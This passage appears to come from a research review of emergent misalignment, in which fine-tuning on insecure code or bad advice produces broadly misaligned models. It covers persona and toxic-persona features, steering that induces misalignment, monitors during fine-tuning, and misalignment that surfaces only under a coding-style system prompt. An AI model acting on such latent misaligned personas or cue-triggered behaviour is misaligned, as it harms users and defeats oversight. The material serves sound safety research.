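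The cluster assumption remains untested. Under this assumption, harm should stay high within a dense group of prompts and drop where prompts are sparse. A rank correlation cannot distinguish such a drop from a steady decline. For example, if bins in order of increasing distance have average scores of 50, 49, 48, 12, 11 and 10, the rank correlation between score and distance is −1. It is also −1 if the scores are 50, 42, 34, 26, 18 and 10.

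A centroid can also lie where there are no prompts. In a dataset of half coding requests and half medical questions, the centroid would fall between the two groups. A prompt near that midpoint would count as more exposed than a typical medical question, although the cluster assumption implies the opposite.

Distance to a centroid also doesn't reflect the chains of close neighbors that label propagation uses. Researchers could test whether these chains matter by comparing pairs of prompts at the same centroid distance, where only one prompt in each pair is linked to the training data by such a chain. If both prompts get equally harmful answers, the graph adds no predictive value beyond centroid distance. The Chicago team has published its data and fine-tuned models, so this comparison would not require any new training.

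## Shared directions for traits and the preference for broad solutions

One possible explanation for how narrow fine-tuning spreads is that a model represents a trait such as malice along one direction, which it uses both when it writes code and when it gives advice. If so, training that moves activations along this direction on coding requests also moves them on other requests. How much an answer changes would then depend on how strongly the trait affects that kind of answer, regardless of how far the prompt is from the training data. Training on code could therefore change a model's advice about marriage, whereas it should have little effect on that advice if trained behaviors fade with distance from the training data.

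### More features than dimensions

A *feature* is a pattern that a model represents along a single direction. Models may have features for French text, file paths or insults, and they appear to have far more features than there are numbers in an activation. At most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another in *d* dimensions, so some features have to overlap, which is called superposition. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) illustrate superposition in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* with a toy model that fits six features into two neurons. Features that often occur together end up with neighboring directions.

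To find the features in a real model, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. For an activation *h*, it computes a list of feature strengths

*f* = σ(*Wh* + *b*),

where σ typically sets negative values to zero, and then approximates *h* as the sum of f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature *i*. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero.

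Minegishi and colleagues use this picture to explain spread. Suppose training on insecure code shifts activations by an amount α along the insecure-code direction. The strength of any other feature *j* then changes by about

Δf_j ≈ α (d_j · d_insecure).

For directions of length 1, the product in brackets is their cosine similarity. A push of 1 raises a feature by 0.21 if its similarity is 0.21, and leaves a feature at right angles unchanged. If the first feature represents toxic language, the model becomes more toxic even though no training example was toxic.

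This derivation leaves out σ and *b*, which can hide the effect of a small push. Suppose *b* = −0.3 and a feature's inner product starts at zero. After a push of 1 the feature is still off, because 0.21 − 0.3 is negative. After a push of 2 its strength is 0.42 − 0.3 = 0.12. Overlap could therefore have no visible effect until training has gone quite far, which might help explain why misalignment came late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

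The formula also implies that equal pushes along two traits should change each other equally, because the inner product is the same in both directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this by checking whether the effect of training trait B on trait A predicted the effect of training A on B. The rank correlation was 0.18 for fine-tuning on example answers and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. For instance, training for spitefulness changed a model's style of reasoning far more than training for that style changed its spitefulness. Training may push some traits harder than others, which would break the symmetry even if the geometry were right, but then the similarities alone would not be enough for a forecast.

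### Closeness to toxic features

To test their account, Minegishi's group looked for features that distinguished insecure code from secure code, and toxic text from other text. They took the 100 features most strongly correlated with each category, then averaged the highest similarities between the lists. Because the features come from ready-made autoencoders, a forecaster could calculate this average before fine-tuning. The table lists the similarities alongside the number of misaligned outputs after training.

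| Model | Secure code to toxic | Insecure code to toxic | Misaligned outputs, secure code | Misaligned outputs, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In all five models, insecure code was closer to toxic text than secure code was. In Gemma-2 2B, wrong advice on health, careers and law had a similarity to toxic text of 0.25 to 0.28, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice. So the measure separates datasets that cause misalignment from those that mostly don't.

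Similarity to toxic features is much worse at predicting how much misalignment to expect. Within the Gemma family, misalignment falls as similarity falls, but Llama has the highest similarity and fewer than half as many misaligned outputs as gpt-oss. Fine-tuning on secure code also produced 56 misaligned outputs in Gemma-2 2B at a similarity of 0.047, which is about what chance would give. For a random direction in that model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 100 others has an average similarity of about 0.05. Something other than similarity to toxic features must therefore have caused those outputs.

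The group also used the measure to clean a dataset. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose features were closest to toxic ones, and trained Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57 (34.5%). Removing a random half left 84. Removing the half chosen by a language model that judged the text left 59, so the geometric filter was not meaningfully better than the language model. There may have been little room to improve, since training on secure code alone gave 56.

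Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They did not move two features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment followed.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Toxic language is only a proxy for what a model learns from insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI instead searched for the features that fine-tuning had strengthened. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ran the same test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.

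They then tested each feature by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model writes. The strongest of the ten remaining features, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, had been most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

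According to the paper's explanation, pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character. Strengthening a bad character makes the bad training answers more likely, which lowers the loss, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely.

Training on a different subject also reduced the misalignment. After insecure-code training, 35 steps of further training on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, and the same amount of training on secure code reduced it to 0.1%. An account based on distance would not predict the first result, because health advice is far from code. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the narrow habit seems at least partly separate from the broad trait.

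The feature can also reveal a change that ordinary tests miss. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Using the feature as an early warning still requires training the model first.

No single feature accounts for everything the models did. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm and satire, fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement, and fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened the most unusual combination of features. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, although steering with other features did. Knowing which features a dataset strengthens might help predict what kind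 of misbehavior will appear, though the team says its understanding of these links is limited.

### Trait directions from the starting model

The OpenAI method finds its features by comparing models before and after training, but a trait direction can be computed from the starting model alone. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Runjin Chen and colleagues computed a trait direction in *Persona Vectors* (2025) by subtracting a model's activations under a kind system prompt from its activations under an evil one. They used such directions to monitor, predict and reduce the changes that fine-tuning causes.

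In principle, one can also score a dataset this way before training on it. One runs the example answers through the starting model, averages the dot products of their activations with the trait direction, and subtracts the same average for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the examples average 3.0 along a malice direction and the model's own answers average 1.2, the model's average would have to rise by 1.8 to match the examples. Unlike centroid distance, this score changes when the answers change, so it could distinguish two datasets with the same questions, such as the upvoted and downvoted chemistry answers that Zhang and colleagues used. Filtering by closeness to toxic features is a version of the same idea.

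In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how fine-tuning moves models along seven such directions, including those for honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that called for it and five that opposed it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They averaged the 150 activations on each side and took the difference between the two averages as the trait's direction. They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and, every ten steps, measured the activations on 115 neutral prompts along the seven directions.

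One axis explained 78.6% of the variation in where the runs ended up. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The neutral prompts covered many subjects, so training had changed activations on subjects well beyond the training topic, as the shared-direction account predicts.

But training on harmless data also moved the models along this axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, only less far. Distance along the axis did not reliably predict misalignment either. Two Llama runs moved equally far, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. A monitor that used the full set of seven measurements did much better. On new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe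 ones. Movement along a shared direction is therefore too weak a sign to forecast from by itself, and one also needs to know which traits move together.

### Removing the directions and adding them

None of this proves that a direction in the starting model causes the spread. Nadaf tested whether one does by extracting a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning, then blocking or adding them.

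For medicine, finance, sports and code, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer's words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf kept four main directions for each subject. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same subspace, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. About 82% of the part they shared lay outside a matching subspace for writing style. The model's representations of reckless speakers in different subjects evidently had much in common before anyone trained it to be reckless.

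The table gives the effects of four interventions on this persona subspace. Removing it from an activation means subtracting the activation's component within it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout training on bad advice | Fell from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove from activations only after training | Fell by about a third | No reduction with a random subspace |
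| Add to the starting model without training | Rose from 0% to 45.4% at the largest dose that kept answers coherent | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without the removal |

The first and third results together are the best evidence that a structure in the starting model can carry misalignment. Misalignment also rose as the subspace was added more strongly, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. The subspace overlaps with a direction for acting as an assistant, so removing it might have eliminated misalignment only by damaging the model's normal role. When Nadaf repeated the removal without the overlapping part, misalignment was again 0%.

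However, the treated model did not learn to give bad advice on the trained subject either. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. The experiment therefore did not separate the broad change from the narrow one. Giving reckless medical advice may itself require the model to represent a reckless speaker, in which case blocking that representation would prevent both. (The two scores also come from the same grading of alignment, so they are not independent.)

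Removing the subspace from the weight gradient had no effect, possibly because training could still change activations along the persona direction in other ways. Suppose a layer multiplies a number *x* from an earlier layer by a weight of 2 and adds the result along the persona direction. If training can't change the 2 but can raise *x* from 1 to 3, the layer's contribution still triples. The comparison with the activation experiment isn't exact, because the gradient runs trained only two types of weight matrix and the activation runs trained seven. Still, a direction that describes the resulting activations may poorly describe the weight changes that produce them. This matters for any attempt to combine trait directions with the tangent kernel, which works with changes in the weights.

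All these measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf mentions that other researchers, using models of two other sizes, also reduced misalignment by removing a persona direction during training.

### Why training finds the broad solution

A shared direction does not by itself explain why training uses it instead of changing only the answers on the trained subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues report that this argument is based on measures of efficiency and stability.

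A linear model shows how a broad solution can have both advantages. Suppose a coding prompt has the activation (3, 1). The first number is the strength of a trait feature active on all prompts, and the second is the strength of a feature active only on code. An unrelated prompt has the activation (3, 0). Training has to raise the output on the coding prompt by 1.

| | Narrow solution | Broad solution |
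|---|---|---|
| Change in the two weights | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Change on the coding prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Change on the unrelated prompt | 0 | 0.9 |
| Size of the weight change | 1 | 0.32 |
| Largest error if noise equal to 10% of the weight change disturbs it | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but the broad one moves the weights less than a third as far as the narrow one. Noise scaled to the size of each solution's weight change also does less than a third as much damage to the broad one. Gradient descent finds the broad solution because the gradient of the output is (3, 1), so the first weight moves three times as far as the second. Getting the narrow solution would require adding the unrelated prompt to the training data and holding its output fixed.

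The preference for broad solutions depends on the starting model. If the coding prompt's activation were (1, 3) and the unrelated prompt's were (1, 0), with the shared feature first and the local feature second, training would change the weights by (0.1, 0.3), and the unrelated output would rise by only 0.1. The change is broader when the shared feature is strong relative to the local one. This may be one reason fine-tuning on the same dataset affects untrained behaviors in some models and hardly at all in others.

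Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push the model from one solution to another. No schedule gave clearly better behavior at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. But changing the learning rate doesn't penalize spread, so they could easily have missed a narrow solution. Schreiber and Goldstein's early checkpoints suggest that models can at least pass through one.

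Nadaf found that a measure of the model's behavior curved about seven times as steeply along persona directions in the weights as along random ones. This counts against the explanation that broad change occurs because the weights can drift along persona directions with little effect on behavior. Small movements along these directions have unusually large effects, which fits the idea that they are an efficient way to change a model's answers. The result also suggests that a penalty on changes in ordinary behavior should be able to detect the movement during training.

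Training can also produce a narrow and a broad solution at once, in parts that researchers can adjust separately. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, trained a Qwen model on bad medical advice using only nine rank-1 adapters. Each adapter multiplies the incoming activation by one vector to get a number, then adds that multiple of a second vector to the model's activations. Two adapters were mostly related to medical content and six to misalignment in general. When the researchers strengthened only the six general adapters, 52% of answers were misaligned, and none of those were about medicine. When they strengthened the two medical adapters and reversed the other six, misalignment fell to 13%, while 30% of answers discussed medicine although none of the questions did.

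### One common direction or several?

If all harmful datasets strengthened the same direction, a forecaster would need to measure only that one. Soligo and colleagues found evidence for this in Qwen2.5-14B. They subtracted a fine-tuned model's average activations over its aligned answers from its average over misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned. When they took a direction from a model trained on medical advice and removed it from the activations of one trained on extreme sports, misalignment in the second model fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

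But medical, financial and sports advice share a format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* repeated the comparison with other kinds of data, including insecure code and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The Chicago team also rewrote the medical and aesthetic examples as requests for short Python functions with the same content. The table shows the average similarity between the misalignment directions of models trained on each pair of datasets.

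| Starting model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

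Datasets in a conversational format gave similar directions even when one was dangerous and the other merely odd. Changing only the format of the medical advice reduced the similarity to 0.46. Across the models and datasets tested, rewriting the data in the other format also cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

The low similarities are not conclusive. Soligo and colleagues had already found that the vector a single rank-1 adapter adds to the activations had a similarity of only 0.04 with their own misalignment direction, although adding either one caused misalignment. The changes the two vectors produced in later layers had a similarity of 0.42. Two directions can therefore be almost at right angles in one layer and still have related effects in later layers. A direction computed by subtracting averages may also include irrelevant differences between the answers. If a code-trained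 model's misaligned answers contain more code than its aligned ones, part of the direction will represent code.

In another experiment, the Chicago team used the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both fine-tunes relied on the same direction, both removals should have lowered the rate. The main comparison has no random direction as a control, so the increase could come from general damage to the model. It also covers only one pair of fine-tunes, with a low starting rate. Still, the result is enough to reject the idea that removing any misalignment direction can safely repair any misaligned model.

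These results are still consistent with the weaker claim that groups of similar datasets share a direction, and so are the OpenAI results. The toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including the one trained on insecure code, but the code model's overall combination of features was the most unusual. In Nadaf's untrained Qwen model, the directions for a reckless programmer lay mostly inside the subspace shared by all four subjects. So a model may have a common direction available and still learn insecure code partly by other means.

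Shared directions did help with one problem where centroid distance failed. When the Chicago team added random tokens to questions or paraphrased them, movement along a fine-tuned model's misalignment direction correlated with harm better than distance did in five of six tests, but the correlations varied widely, from −0.06 to 0.69.

### Training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a reason why code, advice and political opinions would share a direction. To predict text well, a model has to represent the people who write or speak it, including their goals and habits. On this view, later training mainly adjusts which character the model plays when it answers as an assistant. To predict how the effects of a training example will spread, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training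 makes the assistant more like that character.

Bayes' rule gives a simplified version of this inference. Suppose a model starts out treating the assistant as helpful with a probability of 98%, careless with 1% and malicious with 1%. Suppose also that a helpful assistant slips a security hole into a novice's code 2% of the time, a careless one 50% and a malicious one 80%. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate and rescaling gives the following:

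| Insecure answers seen | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 4% | 27% | 69% |

If the user instead asks for insecure code to teach a class, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the probabilities hardly change. This explains the result of the educational control in GPT-4o. Old bird names are likewise evidence of a 19th-century speaker.

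Real training is much slower than this calculation. GPT-4o showed little effect after 500 examples of insecure code, so gradient descent is at best a rough approximation to such an inference. Even so, the first training step seems to reflect some of the inference. Nadaf compared the first step on insecure code with the first step on the educational version, which has the same code. The insecure version pushed the model further toward misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. The difference was small, though, and a first step on ordinary chat pointed more closely toward misaligned answers than either. Implied intent therefore affects the direction of a training step when the content is the same, but it is not the main influence.

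Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no example answers and no prompts like the ones that later produced the behavior. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, so it had learned to associate the behavior with the character's name.

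The broadest test of the account gives it weaker support. Hunter and colleagues found three groups of traits that tended to change together in all three of their models, and these partly resemble groupings in human personality. One group included narcissism, power-seeking and a taste for risk. But training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests and less caring toward the user, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Side effects also depended on whether the researchers strengthened a trait through example answers or reinforcement learning, and a theory based only on what character the training implies doesn't explain that difference. Hunter's group calls the persona selection model "directionally correct" but far from complete, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete it is.

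### Labels on authors instead of prompts

In semi-supervised learning, a label belongs to an input and spreads to similar inputs. If the persona account is even partly right, a fine-tuning example instead labels the author or trait that the model infers from the prompt and answer. The change in the model's answers to another prompt is then roughly the change in the trait multiplied by how strongly the trait affects answers to that prompt, with no term for its distance from the training prompt.

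The two accounts therefore differ on which prompts are most exposed. If only the trait matters, the prompts should rank in the same order for every dataset that strengthens it, but Zhang's team found that the order varied between datasets.

A rank-1 adapter shows how both accounts could hold. The adapter consists of two vectors, *A* and *B*, and adds (*A* · *x*)*B* to the output for an incoming activation *x*. *B* determines which trait changes, and *A* · *x* determines how much it changes on each prompt. The change stays mostly within medicine if *A* responds to medical content, but it is broad if *A* responds to something present in every request. Harm can therefore fade with distance from the training data even though all the affected answers move in the same direction.

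Label propagation can represent an inferred author as an added point that is not a prompt. In the earlier worked example, a request for a function that copies a file (A) had the label 1, and the forecast for a question about what to do on a dull afternoon (u3) was only 0.05. Suppose we add a "careless author" point, linked with weight 1 to each of these two prompts, without moving any prompt or changing the existing links. The forecast for u3 rises to 0.37, while those for the login page (u1) and the office network (u2) rise only from 0.80 to 0.82 and from 0.54 to 0.59.

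The weights for the new links cannot be calculated from distances between prompts. A researcher might get some of these weights by steering, which means adding a trait direction to the starting model. The change in the answer to each prompt would then be the weight on the link between that prompt and the author. The weights on the links between the author and the training data would have to come from the example answers, for instance from how far they lie along the same trait direction.

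## How pretraining and the training context change what spreads

Gradients, distances, graphs and trait directions are all measured on the starting model without changing it. If one of them correlates with spread, the cause could be something else that varies with the geometry, such as how open-ended the prompts are. A stronger test is to change the geometry and see whether spread changes too. In the cluster picture, a trained behavior spreads to prompts that the starting model groups with the training prompts, but not to other groups. If this is right, fine-tuning on the same examples should produce different spread when pretraining has arranged the inputs differently. Rewriting the training prompts so that they fall into another group should also make the behavior spread to that group instead.

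### The same pretraining, run 278 times

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses small models and an artificial task because pretraining a large language model many times would cost too much. The models are trained on seven kinds of statement about 5,175 real cities, for example that the distance between two numbered cities is 728. The statements never include coordinates, but predicting them well requires some internal map of where the cities lie.

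Fine-tuning then taught a new task, which was to give the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, so random guessing would score 6% and always giving the most common angle would score 10%.

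The 278 models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, yet their accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, differences between pretraining runs accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy. Half of the models reached at least 89% accuracy on questions like the training ones, but many of those models failed on mixed questions.

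To test whether the internal map was responsible, the researchers added each city's true coordinates to the models' activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they instead shuffled the coordinates, giving each city a fixed but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%, although these models still learned their training questions. The shuffled coordinates identify each city just as clearly as the true ones, so the gain must come from the cities' arrangement.

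Training can also copy a good map from one model to another. Yang and Park used one of the best models as a teacher and penalized two poor models for differences between their activations at layer 5 and the teacher's. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training the poor models to match the teacher's outputs left their accuracy at 7%, even though their outputs moved closer to the teacher's. Two models can therefore behave almost identically before fine-tuning but generalize very differently after it, and testing only their outputs may not reveal this difference in advance.

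The copying result also holds in Pythia, a family of small language models pretrained ten times with different random seeds. The fine-tuning data stated where invented people lived and which country each city was in, and the test asked for a person's country. Copying a strong run's activations at a late layer raised the accuracy of the weakest 160-million-parameter run from 22% to 40%. Holding that run near its own earlier activations raised it only to 26%, and copying an early layer gave no more improvement than that.

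These results agree with the cluster picture, and so does an experiment on models whose pretraining never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. The models formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalized across the two groups of cities. Training on the missing statements after pretraining did not join the maps, and none of those 25 runs generalized across the groups either. A label cannot spread between groups that have no links, and fine-tuning apparently came too late to create those links.

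Although the geometry of a model's map can evidently determine how fine-tuning generalizes, the team could not identify which property of the map is responsible. Simple summaries of the activations, including their effective dimension and the distance between the centroids of the two city groups, had correlations of at most 0.16 with accuracy on mixed questions. The best predictor tested, with a correlation of 0.32, was how well a linear formula could predict the answers to the new task from the activations before fine-tuning. Of the 27 models that scored highest on this measure, seven were among the 15 that generalized best, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

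All of these experiments studied the spread of skills the researchers wanted the model to have. Nobody appears to have repeated them with an unwanted behavior such as emergent misalignment. Doing so would require fine-tuning many pretraining runs of one language model on the same harmful data.

### Cities that stay off the map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) had used almost the same world to study new facts instead of a new skill. Park pretrained a model on all seven tasks, then fine-tuned it to add Atlantis, 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. In each run, nearly all the statements about Atlantis came from one task. If the model kept a single map, learning where these cities are through one task should have let it answer questions about them in the other six.

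This worked for some tasks. Learning Atlantis through angles improved the model's answers about Atlantis across all the tasks. Learning it through distances improved only the answers about distance, although distances determine positions on a map just as well.

Representational similarity partly predicted these differences. Park trained a separate model on each task and compared how the models arranged the cities. The similarity measure was high when the same pairs of cities had similar representations in both models. Pairs of tasks with more similar arrangements tended to show more transfer in the seven-task model, and the distance task produced the arrangement least like the others. The cluster picture does not explain this, because all the tasks shared one clear map in the seven-task model, so the arrangements in single-task models should not have mattered.

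Distance also did harm when Park combined it with another task. Training on two tasks should help at least as much as training on the better one alone, but pairs that included distance often helped less. In models trained on those pairs, a linear readout of Atlantis's coordinates had errors nearly ten times as large as in models trained on other pairs. A model that saw Atlantis throughout pretraining placed it as accurately as any other city, so its position in the ocean did not cause the errors.

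Park's explanation is that gradient updates need not act on the map that a model uses to answer questions. This fits the tangent kernel, which depends on backward signals as well as activations. Training on distances may store the new cities in directions that the other tasks do not use. The evidence is correlational, as Park points out, but it suggests that even when activations are cleanly arranged, a forecaster needs to know whether the training task will change that arrangement or bypass it.

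### Reusing old features or learning new ones

Every forecast from the starting model assumes that the model's geometry will be roughly the same at the end of training. Theorists call training *lazy* if the features barely change, as kernel regression requires, and *rich* if they adapt to the new task.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out when each happens in a very simple network. The network multiplies each input feature by two weights, one per layer, and the product of those weights is the feature's strength. Fine-tuning keeps the first-layer weights from pretraining and resets the second layer to a chosen size, with the network's output starting at zero. Many settings of the strengths fit the new examples. They proved that training converges to the setting that minimizes a penalty, whose form depends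 on how large the weights were at the start of pretraining and of fine-tuning.

Suppose pretraining gave the first feature a strength of 9 and the second a strength of 1, and the only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 2), whose output has to rise by 1. The table shows the result for three limiting forms of the penalty.

| Type of training | What it minimizes | New strengths | Change on the untrained input (1, 0) |
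|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, reuses pretrained features | Sum of squared strengths, each divided by its pretrained strength | (0.69, 0.15) | 0.69 |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Sum of squared strengths | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| Rich, ignores pretraining | Sum of absolute strengths | (0, 0.5) | 0 |

The same example can spread strongly, weakly or not at all. One type of training between these extremes tends both to reuse pretrained features and to rely on few of them. Anguita and colleagues proved that a network cannot have both tendencies at full strength. The balance depends largely on the relative size of the two layers' weights at the start of pretraining, which fine-tuners usually cannot change.

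The researchers tested the theory on an image classifier, which they pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in a photo collection and fine-tuned on the other two. As predicted, smaller starting weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning. The theory is incomplete as an account of side effects because it resets the output to zero before fine-tuning, which leaves out the old behavior and how hard that behavior is to change.

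A similar network shows how a forecast can go wrong when the geometry changes during training. Both features start with two weights of 0.1, so each has a strength of 0.01, and the network is trained on the input (1, 2) until its output is 1. The starting kernel treats the two features equally and predicts that the output on (1, 0) will rise by 0.19. It actually rises by only 0.06, because a feature's strength grows faster the larger it already is. The second feature has the larger input, so it outgrows the first and produces most of the output. If the network is trained on (2, 1) instead, the predicted rise on (1, 0) is 0.39 and the actual rise is 0.46.

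If all the weights start at 10 and the output has to change by the same amount, they move by less than 1%, and both forecasts are almost exact. A fixed-geometry forecast can therefore be too high or too low, and the error depends on how far training has to move the features. In Yang and Park's experiment, models whose weights changed more tended to generalize worse, with a correlation of −0.40 between total weight change and accuracy on mixed questions. Models with a poor initial geometry fitted the examples by changing it, so a forecast based on that geometry would be least reliable for those models.

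### A better geometry that changed almost nothing

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) changed the geometry of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes four months after June. Earlier work had found that Llama represents the numbers in such questions as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 5, for instance, 3 and 8 share a position. Llama's actual positions are noisy, and it answered only 36.3% of the questions correctly. Most of its errors were on questions with large numbers of months.

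The team trained an adapter solely to move the activations closer to ideal circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. So far this supports the idea that geometry drives behavior.

They then copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model. Accuracy rose by only one point, to 37.3%, when it should have risen much more if the circles were the cause. On a second task, deciding where to break lines of text, training on geometry cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while copying the improved shape cut it only to 12.9.

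Training on the circles must therefore have changed something else, which produced most of the gain. In the months task, the researchers recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most, so the relevant change was in the activations but largely outside the part they had described. Timing may explain the contrast with the city maps. The models that received true coordinates had them throughout pretraining and could learn to use them, whereas Llama received better circles with no chance to adapt. In either case, a direction or cluster that closely tracks a behavior may not be the part of the geometry that produces it.

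### The same content as advice or as code

Researchers can also keep the starting model fixed and change the form of the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* did this by rewriting advice as Python functions and insecure code as advice. In one example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly replies that it rules out donating for at least six months. The code version uses a function that takes the same facts as inputs and returns the same bad answer.

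The cluster picture predicts that the code version will cause less misalignment on ordinary questions, because the starting model's activations for coding requests are further from its activations for those questions. The Chicago team confirmed that the distances were larger, and misalignment fell by about half on average across all the rewritten datasets.

Rewriting the insecure-code dataset as advice should bring it closer to ordinary questions and so *increase* misalignment. The paper's introduction says that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format, but a figure caption reports that misalignment drops when the format changes in either direction. If the caption is right, this dataset counts against the prediction.

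The rewriting also changed the content, not only the format. In one of the conversational versions of the insecure code, the assistant dismisses the safer option as fussiness, an attitude absent from the bare code. All the test questions were also conversational, so a lower rate on them could mean either that the code format weakened the misalignment or that it moved the misalignment to prompts that look like code.

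### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can move in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat in various proportions. Then they asked the standard questions twice, once on their own and once with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, question alone | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
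|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

This is the clearest success for the cluster picture. The chat examples label conversational prompts with the old behavior, and the insecure examples label prompts that look like code with the new behavior. A question takes the label of the group it falls into, and the coding prompt moves it from the conversational group to the code group. In GPT-4o, the proportion of insecure code in the mix hardly mattered. If the labels had averaged out over all prompts, as they do in a graph with too few labels, 90% insecure code would have produced far more misalignment than 20% on both versions of the questions.

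Some questions did not follow the pattern. When GPT-4o was offered a wish, its misalignment did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code, and on other questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Label propagation cannot produce such a peak, because changing labels from 0 to 1 never lowers a forecast.

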